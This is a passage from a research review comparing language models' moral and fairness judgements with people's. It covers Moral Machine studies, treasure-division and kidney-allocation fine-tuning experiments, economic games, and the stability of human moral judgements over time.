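On the moral scenarios of Schröder and colleagues, Centaur performed almost the same as Llama despite its extra training. The two models' ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated at 0.92, far more strongly than either model's ratings did with people's.

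So training on ten million human responses did not teach Centaur to respond to these changes of meaning as people do. This result covers only one kind of data, responses from experiments, and a training set with many pairs of similar sentences that received different verdicts might have worked better. Delphi's training data included such variations, and Delphi handled many changes of context, though on a different and probably easier test written by its own researchers.

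Schröder and colleagues also cite van Rooij and others, who argue mathematically that no feasible procedure can use observations of people to find a program that responds as they do to every possible input. If the argument is right, every model will fail somewhere. But it doesn't show whether the failures will be common, or whether they will concern moral judgement more than anything else.

### Language models on the Moral Machine

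In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) turned the Moral Machine's pictures into text. He described who would die and who would survive if the car continued or swerved, and asked each model which case was better. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 gave a clear choice at least 95% of the time. A small version of Llama 2 did so about 80% of the time, but a larger version almost never did, and researchers can't tell what a model could predict when it won't choose.

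For each model, Takemoto calculated nine preferences, such as humans over pets or pedestrians over passengers. Each preference is the probability of sparing one kind of character minus the probability of sparing the other. Most of the models, like people, favoured saving humans and larger groups, but GPT-4 in particular favoured them more strongly than people do. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group, but when Takemoto asked why, it often answered that fewer people would die. In those cases it had evidently got the numbers wrong, so its choice may not reflect a moral preference.

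*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) is a larger study, covering 52 models. It defines the distance between a model and people as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their nine preferences. Dividing this distance by three, the square root of nine, gives the typical difference for a single preference. The closest model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, had a distance of 0.6, so its preferences typically differed from people's by 20 percentage points. Two small versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, had a distance of about 2.0, a typical difference of about 67 points.

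Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people, but the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. Newer versions were not reliably closer. The distance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, but that of the 8-billion-weight Llama model rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. GPT-4o was further from people than the older GPT-4. One update to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash turned a strong preference for saving passengers into an equally strong preference for saving pedestrians, while people have only a slight preference for pedestrians. As far as the study shows, nobody had trained these models to match the players of the Moral Machine, so there was no reason to expect updates to bring them closer.

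This distance also penalises a model for always giving the majority's answer, which is correct if the task is to predict what most people would choose. Suppose 80% of players spare the humans in every dilemma that sets humans against pets. Their preference for humans is then 80 − 20 = 60 points. A model that always gives the most common response will spare the humans every time, for a preference of 100 points. GPT-4's actual results resemble this pattern, with a preference for humans above 90 points, compared with about 60 for people. Its strong preferences may therefore partly reflect giving one answer where people would split.

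The same explanation doesn't work when models' preferences are the opposite of people's. People slightly favour athletes over overweight characters, while GPT-4 and several other models slightly favour the overweight characters. The two researchers suggest that models may have learned from their training text the principle that vulnerable people deserve protection.

### A model's own verdict and its prediction of people's verdicts

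If that suggestion is right, a model might favour the overweight character and still be able to predict that most players would save the athlete. Asking a model which case is better elicits its own verdict, while asking which case most people would choose elicits a prediction. The rewording test and both studies of the Moral Machine compared the model's own verdict with people's, so their results combine cases where the model can't tell what people think with cases where it could predict their verdict but gives a different one.

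There is good reason to expect the second kind. After training a model on ordinary text, developers usually train it further to give answers that human raters approve of. People may approve of a more careful or generous answer than they would give themselves, so the model's answers can differ from theirs. Schröder and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of ordinary Americans or of an expert ethicist.

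Researchers have shown that the wording of the question makes a large difference to models' answers. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* tests six models on cases in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crimes vary across four levels of severity, and the offender ranges from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. The researchers used 432 prompts for each of three questions, about what is right, what people do and what the model would do.

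When asked whether reporting the offender was right, all the models had a median "yes" rate above 90%, and the witness's closeness to the offender made little difference. When asked whether people would actually report the offender, the models answered "yes" much less often, and the rate fell as the offender became closer to the witness. In a case where the witness's best friend had committed a burglary, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting it was right because justice matters more than personal ties, but that loyalty would stop people from reporting it. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were close to their answers about what is right.

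The models in this study predicted what people would do. People might well agree that reporting a brother's burglary is right and still keep quiet about it, so the gap doesn't show that the models would predict moral verdicts different from their own. To test that, researchers would have to ask the models a question such as "What share of people would say that reporting it is right?" and compare the answers with a survey. The study does show that a model can give opposite answers about the same case when a few words of the question change, so one question isn't enough to find out everything the model could predict about people.

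Delphi similarly rejected 1.3% of statements that various groups "have" certain rights but only 0.2% of statements that they "should have" them. Some of its apparently prejudiced answers may therefore have described how the world treats poor people.

GPT-4o-mini's rating of the shaving scenario looks like a misunderstanding rather than a difference of opinion, because no plausible moral view makes shaving a man as bad as humiliating him. The preference for overweight characters is harder to classify, but asking for a prediction of human judgements would help.

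### Moral information inside the network

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers don't express. Researchers look for this information with linear probes. A linear probe is a small predictor that learns to tell two kinds of text apart using a weighted sum of the values of a network's hidden units. If it succeeds on new sentences, the hidden units must carry information about the difference. The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of hidden values, and researchers can compare the directions for different concepts.

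In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on three fairly small models that had learned from text alone, with no later training to give approved answers. Each of six probes learned to separate sentences about one moral concern, such as fairness, loyalty or care, from similar neutral sentences. The directions the probes learned were distinct but related, with an average similarity of 0.26 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models seem to distinguish unfairness from disloyalty while also representing something the two have in common.

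Further probes distinguished dilemmas in which two concerns conflict from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy. The direction for a dilemma partly combined the directions for its two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself and not a settled judgement. The test cannot rule out a settled judgement, because the probes were not trained to detect one.

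Activity inside a model can also look moral without affecting its answer. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the most active hidden units while a small Llama model answered 54 moral questions. About 5% of the units they examined had descriptions related to ethics. These units ranked higher when the question was about a runaway trolley than when it was about policy or moral theory. Dasdan and colleagues point out that neither the share nor the rank shows whether a unit influences the answer. To find that out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes. The same paper describes a study in which Yu and colleagues did this in several families of models and found that pushing the hidden values along moral directions changed the models' answers.

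## Direct comparisons of human and model fairness judgements

Most of the tests so far concern moral judgement in general. Researchers can study fairness more precisely in tasks that involve dividing something, because they can state what each person gets and how much that person values it. They can then ask people and models the same questions and compare both sets of answers with formal definitions of a fair division.

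In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared the fairness judgements of 150 people with those of seven language models. Each person had answered ten questions in 2024 for an earlier study by five of the same researchers, giving 1,500 judgements on 372 distinct questions.

### Formal criteria of fairness

In one question, the participant plays one of four pirates who have found ten items of treasure. To this pirate, the trophy is worth $43, the diamond $38, the radio $32, the stone bust $31, the basketball and the jacket $30 each, the map $20, the necklace $7, the silver brick $4 and the rum barrel $1, a total of $236. The participant receives the trophy and the jacket, worth $73, and the other pirates split the rest. The participant then judges whether this share is acceptable.

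The table lists several criteria that could decide the matter. In it, *v* is the value of a set of items to one person, and *n* is the number of people. Each condition must hold for everyone.

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | *v*(own share) ≥ *v*(each other share) |
| Proportionality | *v*(own share) ≥ *v*(all items) / *n* |
| Maximin share | *v*(own share) ≥ the most that the worst of *n* bundles can be worth, if this person makes up the bundles |
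| Envy-freeness up to one item | *v*(own share) ≥ *v*(each other share without some one item) |
| Proportionality up to one item | *v*(own share plus some one other item) ≥ *v*(all items) / *n* |

A proportional share of the treasure is worth at least $236/4 = $59, so $73 is enough. To find the maximin share, suppose the participant must sort the items into four bundles and keep the least valuable one. Their best division puts the trophy with the necklace, brick and barrel ($55), the diamond with the map ($58), the bust with the jacket ($61), and the radio with the basketball ($62), so the maximin share is $55. The diamond and the map, worth $58, would meet the maximin criterion but would not be a proportional share.

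We can't tell whether the participant would envy anyone, because the question omits how the other pirates split their items. The participant would envy a pirate who got the diamond, the radio and the basketball, since that bundle would be worth $100 to the participant. An envy-free share is always proportional, because a share worth at least as much as each of the others is worth at least the average.

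Indivisible items often can't be shared without envy, so the weaker criteria exist for these cases. In another question, the participant values their own share at $58 out of $241 and the other three shares at $17, $73 and $93. Their share is slightly below the proportional $60.25, and they would envy two of the pirates. But the $93 share includes a diamond worth $40, and the $73 share includes a silver brick worth $48. Without those items, the two shares would be worth $53 and $25, so the participant's share is envy-free up to one item. Adding the diamond to the participant's share would raise its value to $98, so it is also proportional up to one item.

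### Five ways of asking

Each division met one of the five criteria or gave the participant an extreme share, worth either slightly less than their maximin share or at least half the total. Every share in the three weaker categories failed a stricter criterion, so that the researchers could tell the categories apart.

Thirty people answered each of five versions of the questions. In version 1, they saw only their own share and answered "Do you find your share acceptable?" In version 2, they saw everyone's shares. Version 3 gave the same information but offered a swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping the share as judging it fair. Versions 4 and 5 repeated these two questions and also showed how much the other pirates valued their own shares and the participant's.

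Each model took the place of each of the 150 people in turn. It answered the same ten questions as that person, in the same order, with its earlier answers visible.

| Model | Agreement with the matched person | Agreement with the commonest human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 67.4% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 60.9% | 68.3% |
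| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55.7% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 60.0% |

Larger models and models with stronger reasoning did no better. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, had the highest scores, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, had the lowest. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the seven, scored in the middle.

Always giving the most common human answer to each question would match 81.4% of people's answers, averaged over the five versions, in a subset of 310 answers that the researchers later used for testing. Because this method relies on knowing people's answers to the test questions, it estimates the highest match a model could achieve, though Han and colleagues call it a baseline. The estimate is too high because only about four people answered each question, so no model could close the whole gap between Phi-4's 67.4% and 81.4%.

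### A stricter cut-off

The models agreed with people most often on the extreme shares, where people also agreed most with one another. The results for version 1, in which participants saw only their own share, show where the models and people differed. The figures for people are estimates for a typical participant.

| Participant's share | People who accept | Phi-4 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
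| At least half the total | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximin, but not proportional | 87% | 3% | 0% |
| Proportional only up to one item | 88% | 3% | 2% |
| Slightly less than the maximin share | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Both models accepted a share if it was worth a quarter of the total and rejected almost everything below that. People also had a cut-off, but it was lower. Shares in the bottom row were worth less than those in the maximin row by about 10% of the total value on average, and people's acceptance fell sharply somewhere in that range. Most of the disagreement in this version is therefore about where the cut-off lies. People's judgements here follow a fairly simple pattern, which a formula with an adjustable cut-off could probably learn from a modest number of answers.

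Three of the models wrote out their reasoning, and Han and colleagues had another language model label the main criterion in each answer. In version 1, the criterion was proportionality in 75% to 100% of cases. A second labelling model agreed with the first on 77.5% of all labels. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer, but here it fits the pattern of acceptances.

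The models were also stricter overall. Across the versions that included each type of share, GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free share, compared with 81% for people, but fewer than 1% of shares that met only the maximin criterion, compared with 46% for people. DeepSeek-70B was a partial exception, accepting shares that met each of the five formal criteria about as often as people did. But in version 1 it accepted only 73% of shares worth at least half the total, compared with 98% for people. Across all the questions, it also matched individual people's judgements less often than Phi-4 did.

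People's answers depended heavily on how they were asked. They found their share acceptable in 73% of cases when asked directly, but kept it in only 31% when they could swap. Someone may think a share is fair and still prefer a better one, so the swap question probably measures ambition as well as fairness. People were also more generous than most models. When a swap would have benefited another pirate at the participant's expense, people made it 17% of the time, while six of the seven models never did. Most models' answers changed little when siblings or competitors replaced the pirates, with some exceptions. Phi-4, for example, accepted every proportional share of treasure in version 1, but only 27% of proportional shares when refugees were dividing disaster supplies.

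All five versions asked for the model's own verdict, not a prediction of what people would answer. Fine-tuning a model on people's answers comes closer to testing prediction, because it trains the model to give the answers that people gave.

### Fine-tuning on the pirate questions

Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B by training a much smaller set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. They used 1,190 human answers to 298 questions for training, and 310 answers to the other 74 questions for testing. The models no longer received earlier answers, which may be why Phi-4 without fine-tuning scored only 46.0% on this test. The table shows the percentage of human answers each model matched.

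| Version | Gemma before | Gemma after | Phi-4 before | Phi-4 after | Commonest human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own share, acceptable? | 32.8 | 70.5 | 55.7 | 78.7 | 88.5 |
| 2. All shares, acceptable? | 79.5 | 79.5 | 27.4 | 79.5 | 84.9 |
| 3. All shares, swap? | 70.1 | 16.4 | 80.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| 4. Others' values, acceptable? | 37.7 | 64.2 | 5.7 | 64.2 | 79.2 |
| 5. Others' values, swap? | 58.2 | 17.9 | 60.7 | 53.6 | 66.1 |
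| Average | 55.7 | 49.7 | 46.0 | 72.8 | 81.4 |

Phi-4's average rose by almost 27 points, but much of this gain does not show that it learned to predict human judgements. In versions 2 and 4, the fine-tuned model answered "yes" to every question, so its scores are the shares of test answers that were "yes". Gemma had the same scores after training and probably did the same. Phi-4's score of 5.7% in version 4 before training is strangely low, because a model that always answered "no" would have scored 35.8%. Some of its answers may have been in the wrong format, in which case part of the later gain came from learning the right one.

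The collapse is easy to understand in version 2. A model that always answers "yes" is right 79.5% of the time, and one that gave the most common answer to each question would be right only 84.9% of the time, so learning to tell the questions apart could add at most 5.4 points of accuracy. In version 4 it could have added up to 15 points, but the model still didn't learn to do it.

Phi-4's results on the other versions are mixed. In version 1, answering "yes" to every question would have scored roughly 69%, based on how often people accepted each type of share. Phi-4 scored 78.7%, so it may have learned to reject the smallest shares. In version 3, its score rose to 88.1%, matching the score of the most common human answer, but in version 5 its score fell. Each version had only about 60 test answers, too few to conclude much from differences of this size. Gemma's losses of 54 and 40 points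 on the swap questions are far too large to be due to chance.

Han and colleagues conclude that there is too little human data available for models to learn how people judge fairness. That is plausible, since there were only about 240 training answers per version, but they don't report a learning curve that would test it. They also don't report training a simple formula or a small network on the same answers. If a formula with a cut-off predicted the test answers well, the data would be enough for some learners, and the failure would be due to this way of training large models.

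### Fine-tuning on kidney choices

Models improved much more in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which also involved a scarce resource, human choices and the same fine-tuning method. The study used choices between two patients who both need the only available kidney. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the researchers presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026.

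They began by comparing untrained models with people. In one experiment, 14 pairs of patients differed in age, number of drinks per day and number of dependent children. Most models, like most people, chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker when nothing else differed. The models were less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer. The models also gave nearly the same answer every time. People chose against the majority in 17.3% of cases, while the eight models in that comparison did so in 0.2% to 6.2%.

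The models' priorities diverged more clearly when several features conflicted. In a second experiment, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age first, but some combinations of heavy drinking and illness could outweigh youth. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and two other models always chose the lighter drinker. In a third experiment, the models closely matched people when one patient was better on every count and more than 90% of people agreed, but often went against the majority when the choice was controversial.

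For fine-tuning, Dickerson and colleagues used a dataset in which 132 people each made 40 choices between randomly generated patients. They trained on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in total, and tested on the last ten.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% |
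| Small neural network | – | 76.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% |

Every language model improved by at least 15 points. But the best one only matched a small network trained only on these choices, and a decision tree did slightly better. The tree predicts each choice using at most four yes/no tests about the patients, such as whether one of them is over a certain age. So a short rule predicts fairly well the choices that people in general make in these dilemmas, and what a language model has learned from text adds no measurable accuracy.

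Information about the person choosing helped more. Dickerson and colleagues trained a separate small network for each person on 20 of that person's choices, and it predicted the other 20 with 82.4% accuracy. If its inputs were the six numbers that describe the two patients, this network had 769 weights for its 20 training examples. Its training penalised large weights, which discourages memorising. Twenty examples is fewer than half of Pijkeren's forty-two, so a tiny training set need not prevent a network from predicting well when one person supplies all the answers and a few numbers describe each case.

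Language models made poor use of the same 20 choices when given them as examples in a prompt, and the best reached 64.2%. The personal networks show that the examples contained enough information to do much better, so this failure reflects a limit of prompting and is weak evidence of how complicated people's preferences are.

### Indecision

Some participants could also choose to flip a coin. They did so fairly often across the whole range of scenarios, whereas untrained models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), a Penn State University news article, Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to be the one who decides.

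Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy on the version with a coin from 45.2% to 65.8%. The models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

Dickerson and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn the finer points of human preferences, but the small networks' results suggest another explanation. A small network was 66.6% accurate on this version when trained on everyone's choices, hardly better than Qwen, and 76.1% accurate when trained on one person's choices, though on a somewhat different test set. Whether someone flips a coin may therefore depend largely on traits of that person, which a model can't learn from a description of the patients. People also change their own kidney choices from one occasion to another, which further limits how accurately a model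 can predict them.

### Why the two results differ

Both studies fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B with almost identical training settings. Its accuracy rose by 16 points on the kidney choices and fell by 6 on the pirate questions. Neither the model nor the fine-tuning method can explain this difference, so it must come from the data or the task.

The kidney study had more than three times as many training examples, and they all took the same form. The pirate answers came from five versions, three with "yes" or "no" replies and two with a choice of pirates. A model trained on this mixture might confuse the two kinds of reply, which could be why Gemma did so badly on swaps.

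A constant answer was also right much more often in the pirate study. Always answering "yes" to a pirate was right most of the time, whereas always choosing Patient A would be right only about half the time, because a computer generated the patients at random. To do better than that, a model had to use information about the patients.

The cases were also simpler. Three numbers describe each patient, and a model can compare them one by one. In most versions of the pirate question, a model has to compare four shares with one another and perhaps with a quarter of the total.

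Finally, the kidney test may have been easier. Han and colleagues kept every test question out of the training set, but Dickerson and colleagues split each person's choices into training and test sets by the order in which the person made them. If the random patients had the same possible ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependents as in the first experiment, there were only 630 different pairs of patients. Nearly all the test pairs would then have appeared in the training set, with answers from other people. The accuracy after fine-tuning would still show that the models had learned people's preferences, but would show little about how well they generalise to new dilemmas.

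These differences all point in the same direction, and the two studies can't show how much each one matters. Together they count against taking Gemma's failure with the pirates as a sign that human fairness judgements are unlearnable. Khanna (2026), who worked on both studies, gives similar summaries of their fine-tuning results in *Ethical Decision-making with AI*: models come closer to the majority or the overall pattern but miss finer distinctions.

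### Proposing a division and choosing one

A model can also fail because it is bad at a calculation the task requires. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest way to divide goods among people with different tastes. They took ten problems from a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe, in which people had proposed divisions, and put each problem to each model 100 times.

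One problem involves three goods and 5 units of money:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose A, B and C get goods 1, 2 and 3, which they value at 45, 40 and 45 respectively. Giving the money to B makes all three equally well off, at 45, but C still envies A, whose good is worth 50 to C. Giving the money to C instead raises C's share to 50 and removes the envy, but leaves B with 40. Equality and envy-freeness therefore require different divisions here.

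People proposed the equal division 55.1% of the time and the envy-free one 12.7% of the time. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never proposed it. In another problem, which involved no money, 32.6% of people chose a perfectly equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did.

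The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of four or five divisions, mostly taken from people's most common proposals. GPT-4o chose the equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it in more than 70% of all its answers. Khanna calls this difference a "value–action gap". The models' explanations suggest that it arises because the models often hand out the goods one at a time to whoever values each most, which seldom leads to equal shares, and because they make mistakes when comparing values. Telling the models directly to care about equality didn't help much. GPT-4o then achieved it only about 17% of the time, and the others did worse.

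So GPT-4o and Claude could recognise a division that people favour but usually failed to construct it. A researcher who had seen only their proposals might have concluded that the models lacked the human preference for equality. Gemini and Llama chose the equal division less than 2% of the time even from the menu, so difficulty with calculation can't fully explain their results.

Giving GPT-4o and Claude the menu didn't make them match people either. In the problem without money, both chose the equal division more than 80% of the time, while only 32.6% of people had proposed it. The comparison isn't exact, because the people had no menu and might have chosen the equal division more often if they had seen it listed.

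### Economic games

Experimental economists study fairness through games in which a choice affects how much money people get. In the dictator game, one player chooses how to divide money with another, who has no say. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* reviews simple formulas for such choices, in a 2022 survey of that title. In one of them, the value of a division to the player who chooses is

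(1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × other player's payoff

The weight *w* can be larger when the player is ahead than when they are behind. Suppose a player can choose between $4 for each player and $3.80 for themselves with $7 for the other. With *w* = 0.05, the second option is worth 3.96, so the player takes the equal split. With *w* = 0.10, it is worth 4.12, so the player gives up 20 cents to help the other.

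According to the survey, this kind of formula explains 97% of the choices in a set of dictator games by the economists Charness and Rabin. But the formula's weights can vary, so both choices in the example fit it. It can therefore account for people who choose differently without predicting who will do what.

Language models without extra training do poorly on the same games. In one game, 52% of people chose a payoff of 400 for each player over an option with a larger total. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) reports that models with no instructions about whom to imitate chose quite differently from people. *General Social Agents* (2025) found that people were divided in five of six such games, while an untuned model, as with the kidneys, chose the same option almost every time in nearly all of them.

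In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the first player's offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers, giving up money to punish unfairness, and some experiments have found that they do so more often when sad or disgusted. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used prompts to induce such emotions in language models, and most of the models also rejected more offers. But the paper notes that the models may have learned this result from descriptions of earlier experiments, because the game is so widely studied. Matching human behaviour in a famous game is therefore weak evidence that a model could predict people's choices in an unfamiliar one.

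*Outraged AI* (2025) used a less familiar design, in which the participant is a bystander. A dictator divides 30 points with someone else, and the participant can wipe out the dictator's earnings by giving up as many as 9 of their own 10 points. Because the bystander gains nothing from either division, a decision to punish is better evidence of a fairness judgement than a swap that would make the participant richer. People and models also reported their emotions, and the study concludes that the models gave more weight to emotion than to the cost of punishing.

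*Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (2019) trained and tested two types of network on people's choices in 12 games played over many rounds. Given the players' earlier moves in games left out of training, the networks predicted their next moves better than the other models tested, including several from behavioural economics. Predicting moves in a new game is a harder test of generalisation than answering new questions of a familiar kind. However, players choose moves partly by guessing what their opponents will do, so accurate predictions of those moves don't show that a network could predict which outcomes the players would call fair.

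## How far people agree with each other and with themselves

In the kidney experiments, a small network trained on one person's choices predicted that person's choices better than a similar network trained on everyone's choices did. Some of what looks like unpredictable judgement may therefore be disagreement between people who are each fairly consistent. To find out how much, researchers have to ask many people about the same case, then ask them again later.

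### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone with two children who could afford to pay for a brother's graduate degree asks whether it is okay to refuse. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. It keeps the split between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" verdicts, not just the majority label. Almost equal numbers of dilemmas fall into each of five levels of agreement, from nearly even splits to near-unanimity.

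Language models have probably been trained on much of this forum, so Russo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each post as a neutral story. They then asked it three times whether the story still resembled the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of stories for which the answer was no every time.

They asked each of ten language models for as many verdicts on each story as people had given. They measured distance as the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the act acceptable. If 20 of 32 people accept an act and a model accepts it in 30 of 32 answers, the distance is 31 percentage points.

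The average gap was about 25 points for OpenAI's models and 28 for Anthropic's. Mixing answers from all the models reduced it to 22. The models matched people well when more than 90% of people agreed, but the gap grew as agreement fell. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the gap was about 30 points for the mixture and 34 for OpenAI's models.

### Whether the models or the measure cause the drop

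Part of any gap is due to chance, because two groups of 32 people from the same population will rarely split in exactly the same way. They will differ most when opinion is evenly divided. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between 32 people's verdicts and three alternatives: the verdicts of another 32 people, a program that always gives the majority's answer, and a program that tosses a coin for each of 32 answers.

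| Split in the population | Another 32 people | Always the majority's answer | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 4 | 5 | 45 |
| 75/25 | 9 | 25 | 25 |
| 55/45 | 10 | 45 | 11 |
| Average over five levels of agreement | 8 | 25 | 26 |

On the most divided dilemmas, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points, far less than the 30 to 34 that Russo and colleagues found, so the models did fail to reproduce the split. But the growing gap doesn't show that the models have less information about what people think of controversial acts. The program that always gives the majority's answer is right about the majority in every row, yet its gap grows from 5 points to 45. The coin uses no information about people's views, and its gap shrinks as people disagree more. Both programs have about the same average gap as OpenAI's models, although they fail in opposite ways.

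How much the gap grows therefore depends heavily on how much a model varies its answers. Russo and colleagues also ran the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut GPT-4o-mini's average gap from 34 points to 25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 41 to 29, without changing what either model had learned about people. *SimBench* uses a distance that is identical to this gap when there are two possible answers. It found that models further trained to follow instructions were more accurate where people agreed, while models without that training were more accurate where people disagreed.

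Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving the models more varied reasons. The models' ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. For each answer, the researchers drew a random set of values, based on how often people mention them when discussing that topic, and told the model to judge by those values. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, about what we would expect between two groups of people. On 300 new dilemmas it fell from 24 to 11. More random answers can't explain the whole reduction, since coin tosses would give an average gap of 26 points.

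The result for the most divided dilemmas, where the gap fell from 31 points to 5, is harder to accept. Even if a model's probability of choosing each answer exactly matched the human share, a sample of 32 independent answers would miss that share by about 7 points on average. The answers may not have been independent, or errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out when they were averaged.

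The human verdicts are replies to the original posts, whereas the models judged the retellings. In a check with 100 participants, people who read the two versions mostly agreed about basic facts, such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about. But retelling the posts clearly made the models side with the narrator less often, and it might have changed people's verdicts too.

A fair comparison would give the same text to the model and to two separate groups of people, then compare the model's distance from the people with the distance between the two groups. It would also have the model predict what share of people will accept the act, because a model may be able to predict that opinion is divided and still give the same verdict every time. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) shows how much this matters for general survey questions, using a measure of distance between human and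 model answers where 0 means identical. On a survey of Americans, models that gave single answers scored 0.056 to 0.090, and models that stated the whole distribution of answers scored 0.011 to 0.023.

Training on the spread of human answers also helps. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* trained three small language models this way on moral dilemmas and anecdotes, and their predicted probabilities moved much closer to people's. After training, one with seven billion weights did about as well as GPT-4o. BERT and RoBERTa, which are older and far smaller, still did better on one of the two measures. So even small networks can learn at least some of the spread.

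### The same dilemma a week later

The Reddit data can't show whether people would give the same verdict twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested this with six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can kill one person to save five. They asked 288 people to rate each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not", then asked again six to eight days later. They changed the characters' names so people would be less likely to remember the cases.

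When people rated the same six dilemmas in two sessions, they changed their rating 49% of the time, and 14% of the time they moved from one side of the scale to the other. More than half switched sides on at least one dilemma. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues. Judgements of fairness seem no steadier. For the fairness questions in a widely used moral questionnaire, one team found a correlation of 0.68 between sessions and another found only 0.46.

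A correlation of 0.66 means that about two thirds of the variance between people's ratings of a dilemma lasted from one week to the next. Even a model that perfectly predicted everyone's lasting view would have a correlation of only about 0.81 with their ratings in a single session.

### Repeated kidney choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated the same questions many more times. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people chose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. Three of the six were meant to be easy choices and three controversial.

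| Pair | Choices of the more popular patient | Choices that matched the person's own usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the second controversial pair, one patient would gain 20 years of life, while the other would gain only 10 but had waited longer and had an elderly relative to support. The group was almost evenly split. If each person had answered at random, their answers would have matched their own most common answer only about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 86.4%, so most of the disagreement was between people with fairly settled and opposite preferences.

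Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the remaining changes. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds for the second pair compared with 9.1 for their usual answers. They also changed their answers more when the patients were nearly tied according to weights inferred from their other choices.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues used a similar design in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Each patient had eight features, and six pairs again appeared twice per session. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved several trade-offs. At a rate of 20%, a person's answers on two randomly chosen occasions will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

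To see whether people's priorities changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each person's choices in each session, with a weight for every feature. They compared the formulas' predictions for 10,000 random pairs. Predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the effect was small (a correlation of −0.12). The 147 people with the steadiest answers and formulas came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. The 153 least steady people used more features throughout, and the importance of those features changed considerably from session to session.

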